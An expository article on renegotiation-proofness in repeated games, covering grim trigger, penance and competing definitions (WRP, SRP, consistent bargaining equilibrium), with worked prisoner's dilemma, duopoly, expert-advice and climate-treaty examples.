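# Renegotiation-Proofness and the Erosion of Punishment Threats

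## Why would both sides drop a punishment they had announced?

In game theory, a threat of punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties would have no shared reason to cancel the punishment when the time came to carry it out. Many ordinary threats fail this condition. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, discuss a parent who tries to keep a child honest by warning that nobody believes a liar, even when the liar tells the truth. Carrying out this threat would mean ignoring the child's true reports as well as the false ones. That would be bad for both of them, so after the next lie they would probably agree to drop the punishment, and a child who expects this has less to fear from lying.

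Economists took up the problem in the 1980s. Farrell and Maskin (1989) recount in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that one of them circulated notes on it in 1983 and 1984, and that Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray reached the same idea independently. In their fuller treatment, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin found that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation threats can sustain.

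### The game

The setting is a repeated game, in which the same players play the same one-period game, called the stage game, over and over. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, describes repeated games as economists' basic model of long-run relationships, used to study topics such as collusion among firms, the credibility of governments and the evolution of reciprocal altruism. In the basic model, only memory carries over from one period to the next. Players see what everyone did before and can base today's choice on it.

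Farrell and Maskin's stage game is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single play, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −1), so both defect and get 0. Cooperation also fails if the players know which round is the last, however far off it is. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

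Players in an endless game usually add up payoffs by giving each period δ times the weight of the period before it, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, interprets δ as either a measure of patience or the chance that the game goes on for another period. Multiplying the weighted total by 1 − δ turns it into an average payoff, so a player who gets 2 in every period has an average of 2.

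A strategy prescribes what to do after every possible history of play. The play it prescribes from some point on, together with the average payoffs which that play yields, is its continuation. Average payoffs then split into a present part and a future part:

average payoff = (1 − δ) × this period's payoff + δ × average payoff of the continuation

At δ = 0.9, today counts for a tenth and the whole future for nine tenths.

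### A threat that nobody would abandon alone

The simplest way to sustain cooperation in this game is a threat called grim trigger. Both players cooperate until either defects, and from then on both defect in every period.

A player who keeps to the agreed play averages 2. A deviator collects 3 once and 0 ever after, which averages 3(1 − δ). The threat deters if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.9, the two averages are 2 and 0.3. The threshold depends on how severe the punishment is. In the prisoner's dilemma that Ray (2006) analyzes in *Repeated Games*, mutual defection still yields 1, so δ must be at least 1/2.

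All this assumes that the punisher, the player who is supposed to respond, will actually do so. Ali's game Destroy the World shows how that assumption can fail. Ann and Bob can get 5 each, or Ann can grab 6 and leave Bob with 2. Bob's only weapon cuts Ann's payoff to 0 and his own to −10. If Bob vows to use it forever after any grab, a patient Ann will settle for 5 and Bob will never have to use it. Their plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing plan, given the other's plan. But the threat is implausible, because once Ann has grabbed the 6, Bob, acting alone, would rather not use the weapon.

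Game theorists exclude threats like Bob's by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by departing after any history, including histories that should not occur. Grim trigger meets this condition. Once both players are defecting, a player who goes back to cooperating alone gets −1 for one period and then 0 again, which averages −0.1 at δ = 0.9, against 0 for continuing to defect. Ali proves that checking single departures like this is enough, because a player who can't gain by departing once can't gain by departing repeatedly either.

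The plan must have both players react to a defection by *either* of them, as the Northwestern University course handout *Chapter 14* shows. Suppose each player reacted only to the other's defections. After a lone defection, the punisher would defect. The deviator, having seen the other player only cooperate, would be supposed to cooperate for one more period and get −1. The deviator would do better to defect right away, so that version of the plan isn't subgame-perfect.

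### A threat that both would abandon together

After a deviation, grim trigger gives each player 0 forever. If they resumed cooperation, each would get 2. The punishment is therefore Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other available outcome is better for every player. Neither player can restore cooperation alone, because a lone cooperator gets −1, but they can agree to restore it together. As Farrell and Maskin imagine it, one might propose to overlook the offence "just this once", and the other would gain by accepting. This is a renegotiation, a joint decision made after play has begun to replace the agreed continuation with another.

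Suppose the players expect full forgiveness. At δ = 0.9 the deviator then gets

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1,

which is more than the 2 from never deviating. The threat fails.

The punisher's overall payoff is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7, so the deviation was harmful. But that harm is already done by the time the two sides talk, and they can only choose between payoffs of 0 and 2.

More patience doesn't help. A deviator who is forgiven averages 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 3 − δ, which exceeds 2 for any δ below 1. A milder threat doesn't help either. At δ = 0.9, one period of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation would deter deviation if the players carried it out. The deviator would average 0.3 from the first period, nothing from the second, and 0.81 × 2 from the rest, for a total of 1.92, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. But when the period of punishment arrives, both players would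 rather skip it, because they average 2 if they skip it and 1.8 if they go through with it.

Subgame perfection doesn't capture this because it considers only deviations by one player at a time. In Ali's game, Bob wants to back out by himself. Under grim trigger, neither player wants to back out of the punishment alone, but both would be glad to do so together.

### Why the plan undermines itself

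Farrell and Maskin think there is an inconsistency in the case for grim trigger, apart from the arithmetic. Cooperation is supposed to hold because the players expect mutual defection after any deviation. But they also believe that cooperation is sustainable, or they would not have settled on it. An endless game looks the same from the second period as from the first, so if cooperation was sustainable at the start, it should still be sustainable after a deviation. Players who believe this will not give up cooperation because of one past act, even if they once agreed that they would, so the threat that sustained it disappears.

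The players also can't rely on always forgiving each other to preserve cooperation. A player who deviates without being punished can do so again in the next period. If the other player keeps forgiving, the deviator gets 3 each period while the other gets −1. The other would then do better to defect too, so cooperation can break down.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives a two-period example of this. In each period, each player chooses A, B or C. They get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and 1 each if both choose C. If one chooses B while the other chooses A, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0. Every other combination gives both players 0, so when both choose B or both choose C, neither gains by switching alone. Suppose they agree to play A in the first period, followed by B if both complied and C if someone didn't. Switching to B in the first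 period gains a player 1 immediately and loses them 2 in the second period, so the agreement holds for any discount factor δ of at least 1/2.

If they can talk again before the second period, they will choose B whatever happened in the first, because both prefer 3 to 1. Switching in the first period then goes unpunished, so they can no longer sustain A. The best they can do is play B twice. Ignoring discounting, the chance to renegotiate therefore lowers each side's total from 7 under the original agreement to 6.

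Economists who predict cooperation in repeated games already assume, in a sense, that the players are good negotiators. These games have many equilibria, including permanent mutual defection, and economists usually expect a good one because the players can discuss the game beforehand and choose it. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who can do this at the start can do it again in the middle. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, treat the plan as a contract that no court enforces. It has to be self-enforcing for each party individually and for the pair jointly, because if it ever leads to a situation that both dislike, they will want to "let bygones be bygones".

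Farrell and Maskin assume that history can determine which of two continuations the players follow when each prefers a different one, but cannot hold them to a course that both want to leave. They also consider the stronger view that the past, being sunk, should never affect what anybody does next, and note that it would rule out every threat and all cooperation that rests on repetition. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, makes the related point that the game still to come always has the same structure, so cooperation is possible only because play responds to something besides that structure.

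This is a judgement about what players would find believable, and Farrell and Maskin present it as one, saying they are "skeptical" of equilibria in which punishment hurts both players. Grim trigger is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### What forgiveness depends on

The players must be able to talk after the deviation. Ray describes players who agree on a plan, cut off all conversation, and later carry out the punishment because each expects the other to. Without communication, grim trigger's threat remains credible, since a player who tries to restart cooperation alone gets −1. The argument is also clearest with two players. In a larger group, some members might strike a deal among themselves, and Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own concepts suit that case.

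The punishment must also hurt the punisher. Under grim trigger it does, because the punisher gets 0 instead of 2. A punisher who did at least as well during the punishment as under cooperation would have no reason to accept the deviator's proposal, and Farrell and Maskin point out that such threats can survive renegotiation. In penance, for example, the deviator cooperates for a while as the punisher defects, so the punisher gets 3 in each of those periods.

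Finally, the players must still be able to cooperate after the deviation, and they must be free to change their planned responses. If each had delegated its response to locked code, a program that the players cannot change afterwards, even jointly, the punishment would go ahead even if both agreed to forgive.

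## When does a plan of punishment count as renegotiation-proof?

Whether two players would abandon a punishment depends on what they think they could do instead. Game theorists generally start from a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player gains by deviating alone. They disagree about which alternatives the two players could credibly switch to together. Safronov and Strulovici (2017) remark in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* that "renegotiation-proof" still has no agreed meaning for games with no fixed end.

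The rival definitions classify plans differently even in the prisoner's dilemma from the last section. The four plans below are all subgame-perfect in that game at δ = 0.9.

| Plan | Average payoffs of its continuations |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 each |
| Grim trigger | 2 each before a deviation, 0 each after it |
| Short mutual punishment: both defect for one period, then cooperate again | 2 each before, 1.8 each after |
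| One period of penance: the deviator cooperates while the punisher defects, then both cooperate again | 2 each before; 1.7 for the deviator and 2.1 for the punisher after |

In the last two plans, a deviator who resists the punishment has to start it again.

### Comparing a plan with itself

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations gives both players more than another does. This definition counts only other parts of the same plan as credible alternatives to a punishment. The players have already accepted that they could play those parts, so they can hardly dismiss them as unrealistic when a punishment falls due. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, call the same property internal consistency.

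Grim trigger is not renegotiation-proof, because both players prefer the 2 they get from cooperating to the 0 they get from the punishment. The short mutual punishment fails for the same reason, since it gives each player only 1.8. Penance is renegotiation-proof, because the punisher gets 2.1 from it and would lose by going straight back to cooperation.

Always defecting also passes, because it has only one continuation and so there is nothing to compare it with. For the same reason, repeating a one-period equilibrium forever, whatever happens, passes in any game, however bad that equilibrium is. Every game therefore has a WRP equilibrium, but this also shows that WRP is a weak requirement. In this prisoner's dilemma, Farrell and Maskin find that sufficiently patient players can get any feasible pair of average payoffs above 0 from some WRP equilibrium.

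Ray thinks the definition falls short even as a test of consistency. In his example, a single period has three outcomes from which neither player gains by switching alone. The payoffs are 8 each, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. Suppose the players believe that from tomorrow they will get either 1 and 2 forever or 2 and 1 forever. Neither is better for both players, so the belief satisfies the definition. But even with this belief, they could take 8 each today. At δ = 0.9, doing so and then getting 1 and 2 from tomorrow averages 1.7 and 2.6, which both prefer to 1 and 2 throughout. They will be in the same position tomorrow, so they have no reason to expect that they will fail to take the 8 then.

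### A game in which no punishment works

The WRP test is weak, but it can still rule out all cooperation. In Farrell and Maskin's example, a version of stone-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. In the only one-period equilibrium, each player chooses each option with equal probability and gets 1/3 on average.

The players could do better by avoiding ties and taking turns to win, which gives each about 1/2. A threat to return to random play forever would sustain this at δ = 0.9. The player whose turn it is to lose averages about 0.47 by accepting the loss, and 0.4 by taking a win and facing random play afterwards. But once the punishment began, both would want to go back to taking turns.

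Farrell and Maskin prove that no other punishment works. If a WRP equilibrium gives the players u₁ and u₂, the first period of player 1's worst continuation must meet two conditions. Player 1 must be unable to get more than u₁ in that period, because otherwise player 1 would refuse the punishment, knowing that nothing worse could follow. Player 2 must get at least u₂ in that period, because otherwise both players would have a reason to skip it.

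Let m be the probability of player 2's most frequent move. Player 1 can win with probability m by always choosing the move that beats it, so u₁ is at least m. Each of player 1's moves loses to only one of player 2's, and player 2 makes that move with probability at most m. So u₂ is at most m, and therefore u₁ is at least u₂. Swapping the players shows that u₂ is also at least u₁.

The two players' payoffs are therefore equal in every continuation. If one continuation gave both players 0.4 and another gave both 0.5, the second would be better for both, which would violate the WRP definition. All continuations must therefore give the same payoffs, so a player's future payoff doesn't depend on what they do today. Nothing then deters a deviation, and the players are left with the one-period equilibrium, which gives them 1/3 each.

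This game is a rare exception. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that a slight change in the payoffs restores cooperation for patient players. More generally, they proved that almost every two-player game with finitely many moves has a WRP equilibrium with efficient payoffs, meaning that no feasible outcome is better for both players, once the players are patient enough. "Almost every" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can remove any exception, and that a game that is not an exception stays that way under small enough changes.

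Evans and Maskin consider the efficient outcomes in order, from player 1's worst to player 1's best. At player 1's worst, player 2 has a lot to lose and is easy to punish, but player 1 may have too little to lose. At player 1's best, the positions are reversed. Evans and Maskin show that the balance shifts continuously, so at some outcome in between, each player can hold the other to at most the other's agreed payoff while getting at least their own. They then show that in almost all games the punishment can be made strictly worse for the deviator, as deterrence requires, unless an efficient one-period equilibrium already makes punishment unnecessary.

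The theorem relies on Farrell and Maskin's conditions for when a pair of payoffs is WRP. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found and repaired a faulty step in their proof that these conditions are sufficient.

A more serious limitation is that each player must see the probabilities the other uses to randomize, not just the resulting move. Safronov and Strulovici construct a game in which every efficient WRP equilibrium disappears when players see only moves. The only one left repeats an inefficient one-period equilibrium, and changing the payoffs slightly doesn't allow anything much better. The problem arises because players randomize only if they are indifferent between the moves involved. If one move earns more today, the plan must offset that with a lower payoff later, and those later payoffs can leave one continuation better for both players than another.

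### Comparing a plan with other plans

Two players stuck in mutual defection could presumably think of another plan. Farrell and Maskin therefore treat any WRP equilibrium as a credible alternative. They call a WRP equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if none of its continuations leaves both players worse off than another WRP equilibrium would. Always defecting fails at δ = 0.9, because the players could switch to cooperation backed by penance and get 2 each. Penance passes, because after any history, no feasible outcome would give both players more than penance does.

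Penance meets a still stricter standard. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium strongly perfect, a term they take from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, if it is efficient in every continuation, including the punishments. This standard compares each continuation with every feasible outcome, whether or not the players could sustain it. Farrell and Maskin consider it too strict, because a better plan is no reason to reject the current one if the players would abandon the better plan too.

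Their advertising game separates the two concepts. Two firms each choose high, low or "dirty" advertising. If one chooses high and the other low, the first earns 3 and the second earns 0, and no other combination gives a higher total. If one chooses dirty and the other high, the first earns 2 and the second gets −2.

An efficient punishment would have to make the deviator advertise low while the other firm advertises high. But the deviator could then switch to dirty advertising and earn 2, so the punishment deters only a firm that would otherwise earn at least 2. The firms can't both earn that much, because their total is never more than 3, so no strongly perfect equilibrium exists.

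The firms can still punish by making the deviator advertise high while the other firm goes dirty, and then moving to a split that gives the punisher 2. The first stage wastes everything they could have earned together, but the punisher gets 2 throughout. No WRP equilibrium in this game gives either firm more than 2, so the punisher would gain nothing by switching to another, and the plan is SRP.

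Some games have no SRP equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin's example is Bertrand duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one. A punishment has to keep the deviator's profit low while leaving the punisher a profit. If the punisher charges a known price, the deviator can charge slightly less and take all the customers. The punisher therefore has to randomize its price, which gives up some of the profit the firms could have made between them. If the firms are patient enough, every WRP equilibrium then has a continuation in which both would do better by switching to another WRP equilibrium.

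Farrell and Maskin accept that SRP may be too demanding, because a plan can fail it by comparison with an alternative that is itself not credible. Bernheim and Ray's answer, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, compares sets of equilibria that pass the WRP test. One set directly dominates another if some equilibrium in the first gives both players more than some equilibrium in the second, and indirectly dominates it if a chain of such comparisons connects them. Bernheim and Ray call a set consistent if it dominates, directly or indirectly, every set that dominates it.

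A set of this kind always exists. Players are supposed to resist a tempting switch by reflecting that the new plan would also lead them to situations they would want to leave. Farrell and Maskin point out that this reflection may not persuade anyone if the new plan belongs to a consistent set too. The concept also makes some odd predictions, such as that only cyclic behaviour is consistent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at some intermediate values of δ.

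Baliga and Evans prove that an SRP equilibrium also exists when the players can pay each other fines, are patient, and have enough money to pay them.

### When the players know which period is last

The circularity arises because an endless game has no last period. When a game has a known end, the definition can start there and work backwards. In the last period, the players can only play a one-period equilibrium, and they discard any that is worse for both than another. In the period before, they can threaten each other only with the equilibria that remain. They find every plan those threats can support, again discard any that is worse for both than another, and go back another period. A credible alternative is any plan that survives this process for the same number of remaining periods.

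In the prisoner's dilemma this gives only mutual defection, as it did without renegotiation. Other games have several one-period equilibria, and the players can use a bad one as a threat. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) reviews results showing that, without renegotiation, long finite games can support almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone, provided each player gets different payoffs in different one-period equilibria. Renegotiation makes this set much smaller. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1993) shows that the surviving payoffs approach either a single point or an unbroken stretch of the efficient outcomes as the game gets longer.

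Working backwards can also produce plans in which cooperation breaks down at regular intervals without anyone having deviated. Ray shows this with a lender and a borrower. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a borrower who defaults suffers a penalty worth 110. In a single period, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100, which requires paying back 110. The lender also chooses whether the money goes into project A, which earns the borrower 20%, or project B, which earns 9%. Both outcomes survive because the lender gets the same interest either way and so has no reason to agree to change from B to A.

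With two periods and no discounting, the lender can threaten to choose B in the second period if the borrower defaults in the first. On a loan of 100, this would cost the borrower 11. The borrower will now repay up to 121 in the first period, and the loan can rise to 110.

Now suppose that project B can't absorb more than 105. With a loan of 110 available for A, choosing B in the first period would mean a smaller loan, which is worse for both the lender and the borrower. So the two-period game has only one surviving outcome. If a third period is added before these two, the lender has no threat to make in that period, because the same two loans will follow whatever the borrower does, and the first loan drops back to 100. Adding a fourth period at the start restores the threat, since B can absorb the loan of 100 that comes next. The loans then run 110, 100, 110, 100. In Ray's general version,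 the loan can grow for several periods before it falls back.

### Why the players might accept a punishment that hurts both

The short mutual punishment fails WRP, SRP and strong perfection because both players would rather have 2 than 1.8. Pearce objects that this reasoning overlooks what they would switch to. The plan makes cooperation worthwhile by punishing deviations with a period of mutual defection. If the players skip that period and start the plan afresh, they will face the same punishment after the next deviation and want to skip it again. In Pearce's theory, players do not switch to a plan that they would, after some history, abandon for a fresh start of the same plan. Some continuations of an acceptable plan can therefore be worse for both players than others. Farrell and Maskin report that in this theory the welfare loss from renegotiation vanishes as δ approaches 1.

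Pearce developed the idea further with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (1989). Because there was no satisfying theory of bargaining power, they consider only symmetric games, where it is natural to suppose that both players have equal power. A player can credibly object to a continuation if some other self-enforcing agreement never gives any player, after any history, a payoff as low as the one the objector would get. A plan is a consistent bargaining equilibrium if nobody can ever make such an objection. So a harsh continuation is acceptable if every self-enforcing agreement that avoids it needs one at least as harsh after some history.

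Grim trigger fails this test at δ = 0.9. It can leave a player with 0, while under the short mutual punishment nobody ever averages less than 1.8. Always defecting fails for the same reason. So does one period of penance, because it gives the deviator 1.7, and the deviator can object that the short mutual punishment never leaves anyone with so little.

The short mutual punishment counts as renegotiation-proof, at least if the players don't randomize. To beat it, a plan would have to keep both players' payoffs above 1.8 after every history.

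- If the plan ever has both defect, at least one of them averages no more than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from that point.
- If it ever has one player cooperate while the other defects, the lone cooperator must average more than 2.1 afterwards to stay above 1.8 overall. In this game that leaves the other player with less than 1.7.

The only plan left is to cooperate after every history, including after a deviation, and that deters nobody.

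Penance is WRP and SRP but not a consistent bargaining equilibrium, while the short mutual punishment is a consistent bargaining equilibrium but neither WRP nor SRP. This fits a general result in the published version of the paper (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993). Under modest assumptions, when players observe each other's actions perfectly, consistent bargaining equilibria in endless games are strongly symmetric, meaning both players act alike after every history, even one in which only one of them deviated.

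A lot depends on the assumption that a deviator keeps the same bargaining power as the victim. The punisher gets 2.1 under penance and 1.8 under the short mutual punishment, so might well ask why the deviator's complaint should count. Baliga and Evans discuss a similar complaint about their own one-sided punishments, and doubt that a low payoff is unfair to a player who got it by breaking an agreement they entered voluntarily.

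### How much the past can bind the players

These definitions rest on different views of how history can affect what people do. For Farrell and Maskin, as described in the last section, history can determine only which of several continuations the players follow when their interests in those continuations conflict. Pearce and his colleagues also allow it to hold both players to a bad period, provided every workable agreement needs one.

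Definitions also differ on whether an old agreement keeps any force once the players have replaced it. Farrell and Maskin assume that it doesn't, so the players need each other's consent to go back. They contrast this with work by Peter DeMarzo, in which a social norm supports the original plan and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. A renegotiation then succeeds only if everyone involved gains from it now and at every later point, which protects many more threats. For a class of two-player games, DeMarzo found that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the other could hold them to.

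Geir Asheim uses a similar norm to explain why a player might turn down forgiveness. Suppose player 1 has deviated, and the norm prescribes a punishment that hurts both players. Player 2 offers to skip the punishment and cooperate. If player 1 agrees, player 2 can cheat, leaving player 1 worse off than the punishment would have, and then insist on returning to the norm. Under the norm, both players deviated by failing to carry out player 1's punishment, and Asheim's norm prescribes no punishment for simultaneous deviations. Player 2's cheating would go unpunished, so player 1 has good reason to refuse the offer and take the punishment.

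## Can a punishment be designed that the punisher wants to carry out?

Penance is a punishment that the punisher would rather carry out than cancel. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets −1. After a defection, the deviator cooperates for one period while the punisher defects, and then both cooperate again.

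A deviator who defects again instead has to start the penance over, and a punisher who fails to punish owes penance in turn.

### Checking the plan

At δ = 0.9, the average payoffs from the start of the penance are:

- deviator: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7
- punisher: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1

The punisher would therefore refuse to skip the penance and go back to a payoff of 2. This holds for every δ below 1, because the punisher averages 3 − δ, which is more than 2.

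So a player who thinks about defecting can't count on forgiveness. Defecting brings 3 now and a continuation worth 1.7, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83, which is less than the 2 from cooperating.

The deviator must also be willing to go through with the penance, because the punisher can't force anyone to cooperate. Accepting it is worth 1.7. Refusing it means defecting against a defector, which brings 0 now and the same penance next period, for an average of 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, so the deviator does better to accept.

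A player who defects during cooperation gains 1 today (3 instead of 2) and loses 3 tomorrow (−1 instead of 2). A deviator who refuses penance also gains 1 today (0 instead of −1) and loses 3 tomorrow. Neither deviation is profitable if 3δ ≥ 1, so the players must be patient enough that δ ≥ 1/3. Grim trigger has the same threshold, because at δ = 1/3 one period of penance lowers the deviator's average payoff to 0, just as grim trigger does. One period of mutual defection is a weaker threat. The deviator loses only 2 tomorrow, so it requires δ ≥ 1/2.

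In this game, the chance to renegotiate does not hurt the players. Joseph Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that only mutual defection would survive it. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that patient players can still reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the other could hold them to, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin, replying to the version he published in 1989, accepted the correction and added that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation.

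Some people seem to play one-period penance without instruction. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, reanalysed an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most treatments, each choice had a 1 in 16 or 1 in 8 chance of turning into its opposite by mistake. The original analysis had estimated that a sizeable share of participants played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Bigoni and colleagues added one-period penance, which they call Payback, to the strategies their statistical model could assign to participants. Payback accounted for an estimated 17% of participants when there were no mistakes and 7% to 15% when there were. In the games without mistakes, the estimated share of tit-for-tat fell from 14% to zero.

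These shares depend on which other strategies are on the list. When the list had only five strategies, Payback's share in the games without mistakes was 23%. Payback is attractive when people make mistakes, because an accident interrupts cooperation only briefly. By Bigoni and colleagues' figures, two players using Payback in the treatment with an error rate of 1 in 16 would keep about 89% of the value of error-free cooperation, compared with about 54% for two players using grim trigger.

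### The condition for two players

Penance works in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting while the deviator cooperates both hurts the deviator and benefits the punisher. In Theorem 1, Farrell and Maskin work out how far this extends to other two-player games.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs that the players have agreed on, with each player getting more than the other could hold them to. For any pair of actions a, let gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff in a single period when both play their part in it. Let cᵢ(a) be player i's cheating payoff, the most that i can get in that period by choosing freely while the other player sticks to a. If the players are patient enough, a WRP equilibrium can deliver v₁ and v₂ provided that there are two action pairs, a¹ for punishing player 1 and a² for punishing player 2, such that

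c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂,

c₂(a²) < v₂ and g₁(a²) ≥ v₁.

In words, each player must be able to hold the other below the agreed payoff, however the other resists, while getting at least their own agreed payoff. The condition is also almost necessary. Any WRP equilibrium, at any δ, must have such action pairs, except that the deviator's cheating payoff may equal the agreed payoff. The last section used this half of the theorem to show that no punishment works in a version of stone-paper-scissors.

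In the prisoner's dilemma, a¹ has player 1 cooperate and player 2 defect. Player 2 gets 3, and player 1 gets −1 by accepting the penance or 0, the cheating payoff, by resisting it. The condition uses the 0 rather than the −1 because a deviator who could earn the agreed payoff by resisting would resist forever.

In Farrell and Maskin's plan, the players repeat the punishing pair for a number of periods and then return to the agreed play. For patient players, the punishment must last long enough that the deviator's best single-period payoff plus the payoffs during the punishment total less than the agreement would have given over the same periods. For a player who gets 2 a period from cooperation, one period of punishment is enough, since 3 − 1 = 2 is less than 4. The punishment has to last longer for a player who gains little from the agreement and so has little to lose. If the agreement gives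 player 1 an average of only 0.5 a period, one period of punishment leaves player 1 with 2, against 1 from complying. Two periods leave 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, against 1.5 from complying, so player 1 no longer gains by deviating.

The faulty step in the proof, mentioned in the last section, concerns agreements whose payoffs no single pair of choices, even randomized ones, can produce, so the players have to vary their play over time. As Kivinen and Kuzmics explain, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) could repair it only by proving a slightly weaker result, which requires that in at least one of the two punishments the punisher does strictly better than under the agreement. Penance meets this requirement, since the punisher gets 3 instead of 2.

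### When hurting the deviator also hurts the punisher

In many games a harsher punishment also hurts the punisher more, and in these games the theorem limits what the players can agree on. Farrell and Maskin show this with a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. In their version, production costs nothing and the price is 2 minus total output. The firms' highest possible joint profit is 1, which they earn by producing 1 unit in total. They still have to settle how to divide that profit.

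Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any division that leaves each with something. Either firm can threaten to flood the market with 2 units, which drives the price to zero and leaves the other with nothing. But the firm that floods the market also earns nothing, so both would want to call off the punishment.

A punishment that the punisher wants to carry out has to be gentler. Suppose firm 2 produces q units while firm 1 produces nothing as its penance. Firm 2 then earns q(2 − q). If firm 1 resists, its best output is (2 − q)/2, which earns it (2 − q)²/4. Above 1 unit, raising q lowers both profits.

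Suppose the agreement gives firm 1 a share s of the collusive profit and firm 2 the rest. Firm 2's output q during the punishment must satisfy (2 − q)²/4 < s, so that the punishment hurts firm 1, and q(2 − q) ≥ 1 − s, so that firm 2 is willing to carry it out. Some q satisfies both conditions only if s is greater than 1/9. In the limiting case, firm 2 produces 4/3 and earns 8/9, and firm 1 could earn 1/9 by resisting. If firm 1's share were 5%, firm 2 would have to produce more than about 1.55 units to hurt firm 1. Firm 2 would then earn less than 0.70, compared with 0.95 from returning to the agreement.

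Each firm must therefore get more than 1/9 of the collusive profit. The limit rises if the punishment must be efficient, as in the strongly perfect equilibria of the last section. Firm 2 then has to produce exactly 1 unit during the punishment, and firm 1 could earn 1/4 by resisting, so each firm must get more than 1/4. An equal split satisfies both limits. Renegotiation rules out very unequal splits in this market because the firm with the smaller share has so little to lose that only a ruinous punishment would deter it. Farrell and Maskin find an even tighter limit for firms that compete on price, where the punisher has to randomize.

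Kivinen and Kuzmics apply the same theorem to repeated advice. An expert who knows the facts advises a decision-maker who doesn't, and their interests differ somewhat. Their main example is a long-serving official advising a politician. Without renegotiation, a patient politician can get the truth every time and use it entirely for their own ends, because any lie would lead the politician to ignore all later advice.

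With renegotiation, the politician can't get this outcome or come arbitrarily close to it, however patient the two are. A punishment for the official has to leave the politician at least as well off as the agreement does. If the agreement already gives the politician the most that anyone could get, the only punishment that qualifies is to continue the same arrangement, in which the official is truthful and the politician exploits this fully. The official can gain by lying under that arrangement, so the threat of continuing it doesn't deter lying.

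The politician has to give something up to make punishment possible. One way is to choose a compromise between their own wishes and the official's, while the official tells the truth. In the simplest case that Kivinen and Kuzmics study, the politician sometimes acts on the truth purely in their own interest and sometimes does what the official wants. After a lie, the politician replaces those concessions for a while with the choice that the official likes least. The official then gets less than under the agreement, whatever they report, while the politician gets at least as much. How much the politician must concede depends on how far apart their wishes are. In the standard model of biased advice, Kivinen and Kuzmics find that a more biased expert leaves the decision-maker with less. Without renegotiation, the expert's bias doesn't affect the best outcome a patient decision-maker can get.

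### Groups that share a single benefit

With more than two players, penance can fail even in a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studies countries that decide in every period whether to contribute to something that benefits them all, such as a stable climate. Contributing costs a country c. Each contribution is worth d to every country that contributes and b to every country that doesn't. When m countries contribute, each of them gets dm − c, and each of the others gets bm. Barrett assumes that c > d ≥ b, so no country would contribute on its own account.

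Take b = d = 1 and c = 3, and suppose that m countries have signed a treaty to contribute. If one of them deviates, its punishment is to contribute alone for a period while the other signatories contribute nothing. Each of the others then gets 1. If they instead overlooked the deviation and all m countries contributed, each would get m − 3. With ten signatories, each of the others would get 7 by forgiving and 1 by punishing, so they will forgive.

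The punishers have no reason to forgive only if b ≥ dm − c, which gives

m ≤ (b + c)/d.

The treaty can have at most four signatories when c = 3 and six when c = 5. At these limits the punishers are indifferent, which Barrett accepts. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, state the cap as m < (b + c)/d, which excludes the case of indifference. That exclusion matters in this example because it would limit the treaty to three countries at c = 3, and a treaty of that size would earn its members nothing.

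More countries can cooperate when cooperation costs more, because a higher cost makes going back to cooperation less attractive and so makes the threat to suspend it more believable. The cap also means that no signatory can get more than b from the treaty, since a treaty worth more than that would be worth saving after a deviation. In one of Barrett's examples, b = d = 1 and c = 149, and 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, with each gaining 1. At c = 3, each of the 150 would gain 147 from full cooperation, but the largest treaty has only four members. Barrett concludes that sovereign states can sustain full global cooperation only when they gain little from it.

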